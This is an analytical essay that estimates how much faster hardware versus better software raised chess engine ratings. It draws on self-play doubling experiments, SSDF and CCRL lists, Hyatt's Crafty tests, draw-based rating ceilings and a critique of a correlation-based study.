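| 1997 | Deep Blue, match with Kasparov | 2,850 ± 190 | 205 |
| 2005 | Hydra, match with Michael Adams | 3,160 ± 115 | 210 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz (on a phone), Mercosur tournament | 2,905 ± 165 | 290 |
| 2015 | Jonny, computer world championship | 2,970 ± 110 | 432 |

Regan concludes that progress was steady and that the early estimates of computer ratings were "basically right". For example, a rating chart that Daniel Kopec and Ivan Bratko published in 1982 put Belle at 2,150, close to Regan's 2,180. This agreement gives only limited support, because the margins of error are so wide that most plausible estimates would have fallen within them. The range for Chess 4.7 runs from 1,630, an ordinary club player, to 2,610, a strong grandmaster. Deep Thought's ratings in eight events between 1988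 and 1991 vary from 2,205 to 2,955.

From Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue, ratings rose 730 points in 19 years, or 38 points a year. That is close to Coles's figure of 40, but if the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true rate could be from 11 to 66. The method supports the claim that computers improved greatly, but it is too imprecise to show much about how fast.

Regan also finds that the gains flatten over time. None of his later ratings exceeds Hydra's from 2005. Much of this result is probably due to his method. Regan warns that it really measures similarity to Rybka 3, that ratings above 2900 need some justification, and that it probably loses resolution before 3100. An engine that plays a better move than Rybka's top-ranked move gets no credit for it and may lose points.

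The 2015 championship shows the problem with Regan's ratings. Jonny won with seven points out of eight, but its moves were rated 2,970, while those of the next four engines were rated 3,035 as a group. Over the decade in which Regan's ratings stopped rising, the top rating on the SSDF list rose from 2,808 to 3,334. Excluding the 120 points that the average program gained from new hardware in 2008, the rise was about 400 points, most of it above the level at which Rybka 3 could distinguish good moves from better ones.

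## How many rating points does a doubling of speed bring?

Doubling a chess engine's speed can add anywhere from about a dozen to more than 300 rating points. The gain is largest when the engine examines only a few thousand positions per move, and it shrinks as the engine gets more time. No single number of points per doubling can therefore convert a doubling time into rating points per year. For programs from around 1980, most estimates are between 60 and 100 points per doubling. For the much stronger Stockfish 14, a doubling adds roughly 20 to 40 points in games of one to eight minutes a side.

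### Belle and the early rules of thumb

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play against a copy of itself that was identical except that it searched one ply deeper, so the score measured the value of depth alone. Four plies beat three by 16–4, and five beat four by 14.5–5.5. Under the Elo formula these scores correspond to rating gaps of 241 and 168 points, but a result from 20 games can easily be off by more than 100 points. Thompson then ran a larger experiment in which copies searching four to nine plies all played each other.

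Regan summarises the results as a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, with diminishing returns beyond depth 7. According to Grace, the gain was steady between ratings of about 1,400 and 2,000, and 2,000 was around the level of the best programs in 1980. The computer scientist Monty Newborn later tested greater depths and found a similar slowdown.

David Levy and Newborn estimated in 1991 that searching one ply deeper takes a sixfold speed-up. That is about 2.58 doublings (2^2.58 ≈ 6), so 200 points per ply works out to 77 points per doubling.

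Newborn also had a simpler rule of 100 points per doubling. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, that rule makes a ply worth about 250 points, somewhat more than Thompson's 200. JayRod noted in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that Newborn still gave the figure of 100 in a book published in 2011. The Deep Blue team expected less, about 200 points from a tenfold speed-up, or about 60 per doubling.

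Levy and Newborn tried to confirm their estimate with historical ratings. Between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace objects that this leaves almost no room for better software, which she finds implausible. Also, the best programs were above 2,000 points for most of the period, and Thompson had found smaller gains above that level. If a ply was worth 150 points, for example, then software supplied the other 50, and a doubling of speed was worth 58 points instead of 77.

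Regan makes a similar check in *The New Chess World Champion*. He multiplies the nine doublings he counts since Deep Blue's victory by 50 points and gets 450, which is about the lead the best engines of 2014 had over the best humans. He then acknowledges that better algorithms contributed too. If so, the average doubling must have been worth less than 50 points, or there were fewer than nine doublings. He says the usual estimate had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in the previous ten years.

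Other rules of thumb are higher, such as the 60 points of chess forum folklore. A contributor to the 2025 thread *Multi-Threading at Root* gives 50 to 80, "probably on the low end". These rules seldom come with a time limit, although the gain depends heavily on it.

### What modern engines gain

Modern engines search some lines far deeper than others, so their nominal search depth is less informative than Belle's was. Testers now usually give one copy of an engine twice as much time or twice as many nodes as the other.

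*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a blog post by hippke, describes such an experiment with Stockfish 8. In the first match, one copy had 90 seconds for the game and the other had 45. The difference was only 14 points, but with just 100 games that figure could be off by 40 points or more. hippke then kept halving the times. At the shortest times, each halving lowered the rating by about 300 points. hippke compares the results with an earlier experiment on Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, which fixed the number of nodes per move.

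John Kominek also fixed the number of nodes when he tested five versions of Stockfish, and he reported the results in a 2025 forum thread, *The future of computer chess*. The largest gain from any doubling rose from 100 points for Stockfish 1.31 to 319 for Stockfish 16, which had its largest gain at very low node counts.

*Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports timed games in which an older version of Stockfish gained 218 points when its time was raised from 60 seconds to 480, plus a proportional bonus for each move. That is three doublings, so each brought about 73 points. In faster games, from 10 seconds to 80, two linked matches imply a gain of 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

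| Engine | Nodes per move | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| Houdini 3 | 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| Houdini 3 | 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| Houdini 3 | 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| Houdini 3 | 2 million to 4 million | 79 |
| Stockfish 8 | very few | about 300 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 1 million | about 70 |
| Stockfish 8 | about ten doublings above the smallest search | about 30 |
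| Stockfish 1.31 | wherever the gain was largest | 100 |
| Stockfish 5 | wherever the gain was largest | 150 |
| Stockfish 11 | wherever the gain was largest | 229 |
| Stockfish 16 | very few | 319 |
| Stockfish, older version | 0.3 million to 2 million | 131 |
| Stockfish, older version | 1.6 million to 13 million | 73 |

The node counts in the last two rows are rough conversions from time. They assume a million nodes per second, as the wiki does, and a game of 60 moves.

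Houdini gained 1,920 points over the eleven doublings from 2,000 nodes to 4 million, and more than half of that came from the first four. Stockfish also gains less from each doubling as the searches grow, but the size of the gain differs between experiments. In Kominek's tests, Stockfish 11 gained at most 229 points from a doubling, while hippke reports about 300 for the older Stockfish 8. The reason is unclear, but the two used different openings, and hippke limited time instead of nodes, so fixed delays may have hurt the slower copy in extremely short games. Engines also count nodes differently, so comparing Houdini with Stockfish row by row is risky.

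Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engines Rybka and Komodo, suggested in the same thread as Kominek that the ratio between the two sides' scores grows nearly in proportion to speed, so doubling the speed would double the ratio and bring 120 points. Kominek replied that no single conversion works at every level. Houdini's results support him, since its gain per doubling falls to 120 points at around half a million nodes per move and keeps falling at higher node counts.

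Most of these experiments used much faster games than SSDF's rating games, in which an engine has about three minutes per move. That is enough time for about 180,000 nodes per move on a 1989 machine and 36 million on a 2000 machine, judging by hippke's estimates of Stockfish 8's speed on old hardware. Houdini gained about 136 points from a doubling at the 1989 level, but its gain had already fallen to 79 points at node counts well below the 2000 level. The programs of 1989 were much weaker than Houdini and may have gained less than 136 points, as the oldest Stockfish did. Still, a doubling probably added more points in the 1980s than in the 2000s.

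If computers had doubled in speed on a fixed schedule while the programs stayed the same, ratings would have risen more and more slowly. A straight line on a rating chart therefore suggests that better programs also contributed, at least in the later years.

### Why the gain shrinks

Part of the reason is that stronger engines draw more of their games. Suppose the faster copy wins three quarters of the games that aren't drawn. If half of all games are draws, it scores 62.5%, a lead of 89 rating points. If four fifths are draws, it scores 55%, and its lead shrinks to 35 points.

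Draws become more common as engines get more time. The Chessprogramming wiki gives CCRL draw rates of 31.0% for games played at 40 moves in 4 minutes and 37.2% at 40 moves in 40 minutes. Regan describes a 2014 match between Komodo and Stockfish in which only 11 of the 64 games had a winner.

In a test of the engine Komodo 14, later doublings of the number of processor threads brought smaller rating gains and more draws. Komodo gained 78 points going from one thread to two, with 68% of games drawn, according to fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling*. Going from 32 threads to 64 brought 33 points, with 81% of games drawn. The last doubling, to 128, brought only 4 points.

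The draws explain much of this decline but not all of it. The scores and draw rates show that two threads won about five games for each loss to a single thread, while 64 threads won only about three for each loss to 32. Some of this drop comes from the difficulty of sharing a search among many threads, so Komodo would probably have gained more from a real doubling of speed. The result for 128 threads is especially unhelpful because the machine had only 64 cores.

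*Useful data* has a better test, which varied time instead of threads. Stockfish 14 played the newer and stronger Stockfish 17, whose time stayed fixed while Stockfish 14 received up to eight times as much. The testers used two sets of openings, one of fairly balanced positions and one of positions that favour one side, which produce fewer draws. Each match had about 72,000 games, so chance had very little effect on the results.

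| Stockfish 14's time | Openings | Points gained from eight times the time | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 seconds | unbalanced | 183 | 61 |
| 10 to 80 seconds | balanced | 123 | 41 |
| 60 to 480 seconds | unbalanced | 118 | 39 |
| 60 to 480 seconds | balanced | 64 | 21 |

Stockfish 14 gained much more from the same extra time when the openings were unbalanced, at both time limits. With balanced openings, doubling the time from 240 seconds to 480 added only 12 points. The number of points per doubling therefore depends partly on which openings the testers choose.

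The engines played each opening twice, swapping colours, and the wiki also rates them by a measure based on these pairs of games. This measure ignores tied pairs and compares how often each engine came out ahead in the rest, counting a pair double if one engine won both games. The two sets of openings give similar results on this measure. The benefit of extra time is about 15% smaller in the slower games than in the faster ones with unbalanced openings, and 19% smaller with balanced ones, compared with 36% and 48% in ordinary Elo points. Drawn games therefore account for more than half of the decline between these time limits.

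The rest may come from engines making so few mistakes. Extra search helps only when it finds a better move than the engine would have played without it, and a strong engine with plenty of time already plays a good move nearly every time. Kominek estimates that once two engines average about one mistake per 1,000 moves, most of their games end in draws. In his thought experiment, a game lasts a million moves, so even very rare mistakes would decide games and the rating scale would have room for much stronger players.

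Go is a useful comparison because its tournament rules can make draws impossible. Grace reports experiments in which the Go programs Pachi, MoGo and FatMan gained about 100 points from each doubling of computation in the middle of the range and less from later doublings. Draws can't explain the smaller gains, so the results suggest that returns would diminish even without draws. They don't show how large the effect is in chess, because these programs searched by playing out many random games, a different method from a chess engine's.

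### Is there a highest possible rating?

Draws also limit how far one player's rating can be above another's. *The New Chess World Champion* gives the example of a human rated 2,800 who draws one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest, scoring 1%. By the Elo formula, the engine is then 798 points ahead, at about 3,600. To reach 4,000 against the same human, an engine could allow only one draw in 500 games.

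By the same reasoning, a perfect player could be rated at most about 380 points above engines that draw one game in five against it. Regan guesses that the best engines of 2014, rated about 3,300, could draw that often against any opponent, so the highest possible rating would be just under 3,700.

Stockfish 17.1 had 3,792 points on CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, above that ceiling. This doesn't refute the argument, since blitz games produce fewer draws than slow ones and Stockfish's rating comes mostly from games against opponents much stronger than the engines of 2014. Those engines may also draw fewer than one game in five against the best modern ones, and the estimate depends on a guess about how often they draw.

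Regan also estimates the rating limit without using draws. His method of rating players by their moves would give an error-free player 3,570 points when he uses Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves, and under 3,500 when he adds Houdini. But he warns that the relationship between errors and ratings may curve upward beyond the range of the human players he fitted it to. He mentions another discussion of diminishing returns that put the limit at 4,000 to 4,500.

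More recently, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, argued in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player will ever exceed a rating of about 4,000. He reasons that chess is a draw with perfect play, and that a player rated about 4,000 could steer any game to a draw. He developed the article through a conversation with ChatGPT and asked it to draw a rating curve that levels off at 4,000, so the curve is not independent evidence for that limit.

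Regan's reasoning supports the existence of a rating ceiling but can't establish how high it is. Two players who never lose would draw every game against each other and have equal ratings, but those draws wouldn't determine what the ratings were. A perfect player's rating would depend on how often it beat weaker opponents, which Regan had to guess.

One of Friedel's readers, jbuczyna, says he calculated a rating limit of about 3,800 around 2010 by extrapolating the rise in draws at longer time limits and higher ratings. He now thinks 3,700 may be closer. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread about Komodo, Laskos estimates a limit of 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL's scale from a similar trend, and expects every game between copies of Komodo to be a draw at that level. Kominek's experiments, which used shuffled starting positions, point to a limit very close to 4,000. He expects a lower limit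 on CCRL because its openings are balanced, and perhaps 4,500 with openings that favour one side.

These estimates range from 3,500 to 4,500 because each applies to a particular group of opponents and set of openings. For the history of chess engines, the exact number matters much less than the fact that an engine near the limit gains little from any improvement in hardware or software. Slow progress at the top of a rating list could mean that engines are nearly perfect by that list's standards, rather than that programmers have run out of ideas.

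### Does self-play exaggerate the gain?

Most of these measurements come from an engine playing a copy of itself. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, so the faster one has all its opponent's knowledge and also searches deeper. An unrelated opponent may correctly evaluate positions that both copies misjudge, and extra speed may help less against it. Self-play could therefore overstate the gain from faster hardware on a rating list, where engines play a variety of opponents.

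The Stockfish wiki allows a rough check. In games with about five seconds a side and balanced openings, a 20% difference in time between two copies of Stockfish 14 was worth 29 points. That works out to about 110 points per doubling if one copy had 20% more time than the other, or 90 if it had 20% less. Stockfish 14 gained only 49 points per doubling when its time against Stockfish 17 rose from 10 seconds to 40.

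Some of the difference must come from the longer games, since the gain from extra time falls as games get longer. The older version of Stockfish's gain per doubling fell by almost half between the 10-second and 60-second tests. At that rate of decline, Stockfish 14 would gain roughly 60 to 70 points per doubling from self-play between 10 and 40 seconds, which is still more than 49. This is weak evidence that self-play overstates the gain, probably by less than half. Stockfish 14 and 17 are closely related, so the difference could be larger against an unrelated engine.

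SSDF's ratings are consistent with this. The average program gained 120 points when SSDF changed machines in 2008, or about 46 per doubling if the new machine was six times faster. That is less than most of the self-play results, but the sixfold figure assumes that every program made good use of four cores. If many used only one, the gain per doubling was higher.

### The forecasts of 1990

Builders of chess machines needed to know how much strength extra speed added, because they had to decide whether faster hardware alone could beat the world champion. In 1990 two groups with links to Carnegie Mellon University gave opposite answers.

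Hans Berliner's group, which had built HiTech, ran extensive self-play experiments and concluded that such projections had "time and again been found to overestimate the actual gain". According to Regan, the group believed that deeper search could not make up for a large enough gap in chess knowledge. They wrote that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to world championship chess "in any foreseeable time".

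Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other builders of Deep Thought projected that a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, and important lines extended beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3,400.

Thompson's 200 points per ply gives almost the same number. A chart Hans Moravec published in 1998 puts Deep Thought II, an improved version of the machine, near 2,700 points at 11 plies. Three or four more plies at 200 points each would raise its rating to between 3,300 and 3,500. The ratings on Moravec's chart rise with depth in nearly a straight line up to that machine.

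Deep Blue was weaker than the rule predicts. The rule gives 3,100 points for the 13 plies that Moravec lists, but he rates Deep Blue at only 2,700 to 2,750. His figure may be too low, since Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov in 1997, equivalent to a lead of about 60 points over Kasparov's rating of around 2,800. That would still leave it more than 200 points short of 3,100. Six games are too few to settle its true strength, but Regan's rating of its moves, 2,850, is also well below the prediction.

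Regan concludes that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts. Berliner's group was right that projections from search depth were too optimistic, but wrong about how far away a championship-level machine was. Their forecast, however, assumed that chess knowledge would stay at its 1990 level. Deep Blue's designers improved its evaluation as well as its speed, so its victory doesn't show that speed alone was enough.

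The rule of 200 points per ply does not work for later engines. Regan reports that Stockfish 8 gets to depth 26 within 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC. Counting 200 points for each ply beyond Deep Thought II's 11 would give it 5,700 points, but no engine in the competition ratings he cites was above 3,230. Diminishing returns explain part of the gap. Stockfish also reaches such depths by skipping or shortening most lines, so each of its plies takes far less work than one of Belle's and adds fewer points. *Multi-Threading at Root* gives a branching factor of 1.8 and 50 to 80 points per doubling, which makes an extra ply worth only about 40 to 70 points.

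Thompson's own forecast was more accurate. In a 2005 interview he recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s suggesting that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

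## Which doubling time fits the chess record?

Ratings alone cannot show whether 18 months or two years is the better figure, because a short doubling time with a small gain per doubling can produce the same yearly rise as a longer one with a larger gain. Measuring hardware's contribution requires separate evidence of how much faster computers became and how much the extra speed raised ratings. Several well-known calculations use assumed values for one or both, so their results depend partly on the doubling time assumed.

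### Regan's nine doublings

Regan's calculation in *The New Chess World Champion* assumes a two-year doubling time and 50 points per doubling. He writes that the result, 450 points from nine doublings, "again checks out" against the lead that engines had over the best humans. An 18-month doubling time would fit equally well if each doubling were worth 37.5 points, because 12 doublings would also give 450 points.

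Neither doubling time leaves any of the gain to be explained by better software. Regan also mentions a lower value of 30 points per doubling. At that value, the two-year doubling time gives nine doublings and 270 points from hardware, leaving 180 for software. The 18-month doubling time gives 12 doublings and 360 points, leaving 90, so switching to it would halve the software contribution.

The calculation also starts from an unusually fast machine. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), a study of how faster computers improved results in chess and four other fields, gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions per second. Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 per second on one thread of Pohl's notebooks. Engines count positions differently, but the PC programs of 2014 almost certainly searched fewer per second than Deep Blue. They were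 not nine doublings faster, so better software must have supplied most of the 450 points, and perhaps all of them.

Regan's arithmetic can seem to work even where hardware plays almost no part. He put the best engine of 2014 at about 3,300 points, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on CCRL's 15-minute list in April 2026 as 3,652, about 350 points higher. Between five and six more doublings at 50 points each would account for about 280 points of that gain. But CCRL shortens the time limit on faster computers, so the gain must have come from better programs, extra processor cores or changes in how CCRL calculates ratings.

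Regan warned against projecting such a rate forward. He measures the depth of a game by the number of 200-point steps from a beginner to the world champion. He gives 14 for shogi (Japanese chess), where computers had almost caught up with humans, and 25 for Go. At nine years per step, the 11 extra steps would have given Go players another 99 years, but Regan said they should not count on that because better algorithms can produce sudden jumps. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016.

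### The Crafty comparison

Robert Hyatt measured the contributions of hardware and software for his own engine, Crafty. He reported the results in 2010 in *Final results*, under his forum name, bob. Crafty 23.4, then his strongest version, and Crafty 10.18, from 1995, each played two runs of about 30,000 games against the same opponents, on the same hardware and at the same time limits. Software changes made the newer version 360 points stronger.

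Hyatt measured the hardware gain by running the 1995 version on a modern machine. It had examined 20,000 positions per second on a 90-megahertz Pentium, and it examined 30 million on a six-core Intel i7. He reduced the second figure to an effective 22.5 million, using his rule of thumb for parallel search. That gives a speed-up of a little over 1,000 times, or about ten doublings.

Hyatt next gave the 1995 version half its normal time, which lowered its rating by 76 points, and then a quarter, which lowered it by another 88. Using a rough average of 80 points per doubling, he estimated that the ten doublings added 800 points. That makes the hardware share 69% and the software share 31%, which he describes as roughly two to one.

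Ten doublings in 15 years is one every 18 months. This rate comes from the speeds Hyatt reported, not from an assumption. If speed had doubled every two years, there would have been 7.5 doublings, worth 600 points, and the hardware share would have been 62.5%.

A later account, VandeWettering's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (2014), gives confusing dates. It puts the two versions of Crafty 15 years apart but dates the thousandfold speed-up to "between 1995 and 2006". A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, which over 11 years would be one every 13 months. The 2006 date probably comes from an earlier thread, *harware vs software advances* [sic], in which Hyatt used an eight-core machine that he called 2006 hardware.

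That machine had two four-core chips and was only slightly slower than the six-core i7, so it too ran Crafty more than 1,000 times as fast as the old Pentium. Someone willing to pay for two chips could therefore get the thousandfold gain by about 2006, and it was available on a single chip by 2010. The doubling time depends on which machines we compare, even when we use measured speeds.

Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, argued in the same thread that Hyatt's speed-up was much too large. An older engine, Rebel, ran only 100 times faster on modern hardware. Crafty was designed to work with 64-bit numbers, and Dailey thought the 32-bit Pentium had slowed it by a factor of 1.5, or at most 2. He also objected that workstations faster than the Pentium existed in 1995. Hyatt replied that almost nobody in computer chess had used them.

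The textbook's growth rates for processors suggest that both men's measurements were reasonable. At those rates, a single processor became about 120 times faster between 1995 and 2010, which is close to Rebel's 100-fold gain. Crafty's speed on one core rose 250-fold, from 20,000 to 5 million positions per second, or 125-fold after dividing by 2 to exclude the gain from 64-bit chips. A typical program on one core therefore doubled in speed about every 2.2 years. Crafty doubled every 18 months because it also gained from 64-bit chips and extra cores.

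The choice of engine also affects the estimate of software progress. Crafty was near the top in 1996, when two versions of it finished third and fourth in a world championship for microcomputers. By 2010 it was about 300 points behind Rybka on the rating lists, though Hyatt thought the true gap was nearer 200. A forum member called rbarreira pointed out that an estimate for chess as a whole should include this gap, which would raise software's contribution from 360 points to between 560 and 660. Hyatt agreed that hardware's lead would then be much smaller.

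| Hardware speed-up, 1995–2010 | Doublings | Points at 80 each | Hardware share, Crafty's software gain | Hardware share, best engine's software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 times (Hyatt) | 10 | 800 | 69% | 55–59% |
| 181 times (two-year doubling) | 7.5 | 600 | 62.5% | 48–52% |
| 100 times (Rebel) | 6.6 | 530 | 60% | 45–49% |

Changing the doubling time from 18 months to two years lowers the hardware share by about seven percentage points, while using the best engine instead of Crafty lowers it by 10 to 14 points.

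All of these shares are calculated from gains that are probably too large. A reader asked how Crafty could have beaten grandmasters in 1995 if it was over 1,100 points weaker than in 2010. Hyatt answered that those were blitz games, but added that he didn't particularly trust either the 360-point or the 800-point figure. He expected more accurate figures to be smaller but in the same ratio.

There is little reason to expect the ratio to stay the same. Hyatt measured the 360 points directly, but he tested only two of the ten doublings and assumed that the other eight were worth about as much. This assumption could matter, because his figures imply faster progress than SSDF recorded. SSDF's leader rose from 2,418 points in 1997 to 3,227 in 2010, or 62 a year, while Hyatt's 800 points from hardware, plus 560 to 660 from software, would be 91 to 97 a year.

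The software and hardware contributions add up to more than the total gain on SSDF's list, so at least one must be too high for that list. The SSDF machine of 2010 was slower than Hyatt's i7, which explains a small part of the discrepancy. If the software figure is right, software added 37 to 44 points a year and hardware added the remaining 18 to 25, or 29–40% of the total. If the hardware figure is right, hardware added 53 points a year, or 86%. This range for hardware is far wider than the difference between the two doubling times.

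### Two more estimates from the forums

The January 2009 thread *Hardware vs Software* covers the previous ten years. In it, michiguel used ratings from CCRL's fast games to compare Rybka with Fritz 5.32, an engine from the end of 1998. On the same hardware, Rybka was 622 points stronger.

The participants disagreed about how much faster hardware had become. Hyatt compared a Pentium II from 1998 with a new four-core i7 and found that Crafty ran 200 times faster on the i7, which is a doubling every 1.3 years. Uri Blass recalled speed-ups of roughly 2.5, 3 and 10 between SSDF's successive test machines, which multiply to a 75-fold speed-up, or a doubling every 1.6 years. At michiguel's value of 75 points per doubling, hardware added 570 points by Hyatt's figure and 470 by Blass's. michiguel concluded that hardware and software had contributed about equally.

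Here too, the contributions add up to more than engines gained. SSDF's leader rose 820 points between 1997 and 2008, but the 622 points from software and 470 from hardware make 1,092. The value of 75 points per doubling is probably too high. When SSDF switched to a machine that Blass remembered as ten times faster, the average program gained 120 points, or only 36 per doubling. At that rate, his 75-fold speed-up added about 225 points. Together with the 622 from software, that makes 847, which is close to the actual rise, and hardware contributed 27% of it. The match is partly luck, since the software figure comes from fast games on another list and Blass was quoting speeds from memory. But it suggests that a doubling in those years added much less than 75 points in SSDF's slow games.

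hippke, whose experiments with Stockfish 8 appear in the previous section, made a rougher forum estimate for the eight years or so up to 2021. Stockfish had gained about 700 points on constant hardware, and hippke credited faster computers with another 375, at 70 points per doubling. That is 5.4 doublings, or one every 18 months. (hippke gives the speed-up as 400-fold, but 400-fold would be worth about 600 points. The arithmetic works for 40-fold, so the extra zero is probably a slip.)

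These figures give software 65% of the gain, which hippke rounded to 70%. With a two-year doubling time, hardware would have added 280 points and software's share would be 71%. But neither doubling time fits the period. At the textbook's rates, the speed of a single processor only about doubled between 2013 and 2021. Even if a typical machine also doubled its number of cores, hardware added no more than about 150 points at hippke's value per doubling, and software's share was at least 80%. Stockfish's 700 points may be too high, since they come from matches between versions of the same engine, but the true gain would have to be about 150 points or less for software's share to fall to half.

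### Hardware points per year

The two assumptions interact in the formula that converts a doubling time into points per year. Each entry below gives the points that hardware adds per year, followed by their share of SSDF's average yearly gain of 50 points.

| Points per doubling | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 (40%) | 15 (30%) | 11 (22%) |
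| 50 | 33 (67%) | 25 (50%) | 19 (37%) |
| 60 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 22 (44%) |
| 80 | 53 (107%) | 40 (80%) | 30 (59%) |

The last column uses the average doubling time for a single processor from 1984 to 2026, assuming speed has kept growing at the textbook's latest rate of 9% a year. The entry above 100% means hardware added more than the whole gain, which is possible only if software made engines weaker. For hardware to explain exactly the whole gain, each doubling of speed would have to add 75 points if doublings came every 18 months, 100 if every two years, or 135 if every 2.7 years.

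No single row of the table fits the whole record, because a doubling was worth more in the early years. Hardware alone could just about explain the gains of that period. From 1985 to 2003 the top program on the SSDF rating list gained 54 points a year, while processor speed doubled roughly every 20 months, so each doubling would have to be worth about 90 points to explain the whole gain. That is near the top of the 60 to 100 points estimated for programs from around 1980, and later programs gained less from each doubling.

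Hardware alone cannot explain the gains after 2003. The leading engine gained 40 points a year, while speed doubled about every three years, even with eight cores in use. For hardware to account for the whole gain, each doubling would have to add 120 points, far more than the 79 that Houdini gained in its longest searches or the 21 to 39 that Stockfish 14 gained in its slower test. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, hardware supplied 10 to 20 of the 40 points a year, or 25–50%.

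### Did hardware supply half of the gain?

Grace concludes that the evidence is consistent with hardware being responsible for "approximately half of all progress", but she calls the estimates very noisy. Half the progress is 25 points a year, which matches the table's figure for a two-year doubling time at 50 points per doubling, though Grace does not derive her estimate from a doubling time. At 60 points per doubling, the folk value she quotes, hardware would supply 60% of the gain with a two-year doubling time and 80% with an 18-month one. For hardware to supply half the gain at that value, the doubling time would have to be 2.4 years.

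Software contributed a larger share of progress in chess than in most fields Grace studied. Across the fields, she found that gains from better algorithms were generally 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the progress.

SSDF's changes of machine provide a rough check on the later years. The top rating on its list rose 697 points between 2001, on the Athlon, and 2017, on the Ryzen. The first change added 120 points for the average program, and the second added 85 for Arasan 23.4. If Arasan is typical, hardware supplied about 205 of the 697 points, or 29%. One engine is weak evidence, and the leaders may have made better use of extra cores than the average program did. Still, the hardware contribution would have to be 70% larger to account for half the gain.

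Recent software progress also makes it difficult to credit hardware with more than half of the gain in strength. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on neural networks for chess, cites a gain of about 46 points from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17, which took 14 months to develop. That is about 39 points a year without faster computers, although tests against closely related engines may exaggerate it. Half is a reasonable estimate of hardware's share for the whole period since 1984, which includes early years when the share was larger, but it is probably too high for the years since 2000.

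### What an 88% correlation means

Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues give a much higher figure for hardware. They collected the ratings and search speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against humans, and the later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship.

The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while the number of positions they examined per second grew by 38% a year. At that rate, their speed doubled every 2.15 years, which is much closer to two years than to 18 months. But this growth rate describes the machines that chess teams used, so it depends on their budgets as well as on progress in chips. The cost of those machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. The growth rate also depends on programming, because more efficient code examines more positions per second on the same computer.

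They then fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 programs against the logarithm of their search speed. A tenfold increase in speed went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. They attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithms that improved independently of computing power.

The 88% of variation explained measures how close the ratings lie to the fitted line, not how much of the progress hardware caused. Any two quantities that both rise steadily for decades will lie close to such a line, even if neither affects the other.

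Suppose that a doubling of speed adds 40 rating points and happens every two years, while better programs add 20 points a year. Hardware and software then each add 20 points a year, so ratings rise by 80 points in the two years it takes speed to double. A regression that includes only speed will attribute all 80 points to the doubling, which is twice its real value. If progress is perfectly steady, speed will also explain 100% of the variation in ratings, but so would any measure of software quality that rose just as steadily.

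Estimating hardware's share of the gain requires knowing how many rating points a doubling adds when the program stays the same. With a doubling time of 2.15 years and 73 points per doubling, hardware would have added 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or 90%, but the 73-point figure already includes whatever software contributed. At the 60 points per doubling that Deep Blue's designers expected, hardware would have added 28 points a year, or 74%. At 40 points, it would have added 19, or about half.

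The study's results for Go show that computing power can have the same apparent effect on strength in two games but explain very different shares of the variation. A tenfold increase in computing power went with 246 more points in Go, almost exactly as in chess. But it explained only 49% of the variation in Go, because the programs were scattered more widely around the fitted line.

Thompson and colleagues recognize that two trends rising together don't prove that one caused the other. They rely instead on experiments in which engineers gave a system more computing power and its results improved, and on the large sums people paid for faster machines. This is good evidence that computing power helps, and self-play matches between fast and slow copies of an engine support the same conclusion. But the experiments and spending don't justify using the historical slope of 242 points as the size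 of the effect. Thompson and colleagues note that their argument may be weaker for chess since 1997, when teams began to spend less on hardware and may have been less careful to check that it improved play.

Their supplement includes a test that removes the shared upward trend by comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power. The estimated effect in chess falls from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, or 28 per doubling, and computing power explains only 3% of the variation. At 28 points per doubling, hardware would have added 13 points a year, about a third of the total. The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 55 points per tenfold increase, so the true value could be anything from zero to about 60 points per doubling.

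As they point out, the test may also understate the effect of hardware, because it counts only immediate gains and programmers may need time to take advantage of a faster machine. If so, part of the hardware gain depends on programming. They accordingly credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it" with half or more of the improvement, so their hardware share includes some software.

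## What happens when old and new programs meet on different hardware?

New chess programs easily beat old ones on equal machines, and some have won even when the old program ran on a much faster computer. On a list that gives every engine the same computing power, the best single-core engine gained a little over 40 rating points a year between 2006 and 2024. In tests that consider both hardware and software, faster hardware usually accounts for about a third of the total gain.

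Running old and new programs on different hardware can separate the effects of hardware and software, which a line fitted to historical ratings cannot do because both improved together. A tester can keep the computer fixed and change the program, or keep the program fixed and change the computer.

### Programs of different ages on equal hardware

Grace used CCRL's list to compare two versions of Rybka. Version 1.1, the best engine in 2006, has 2,892 points, and version 4.1, released about five years later, has 3,102. (She gives the difference as 204 points, although the two ratings are 210 apart.) Either way, Rybka gained about 40 points a year without faster hardware.

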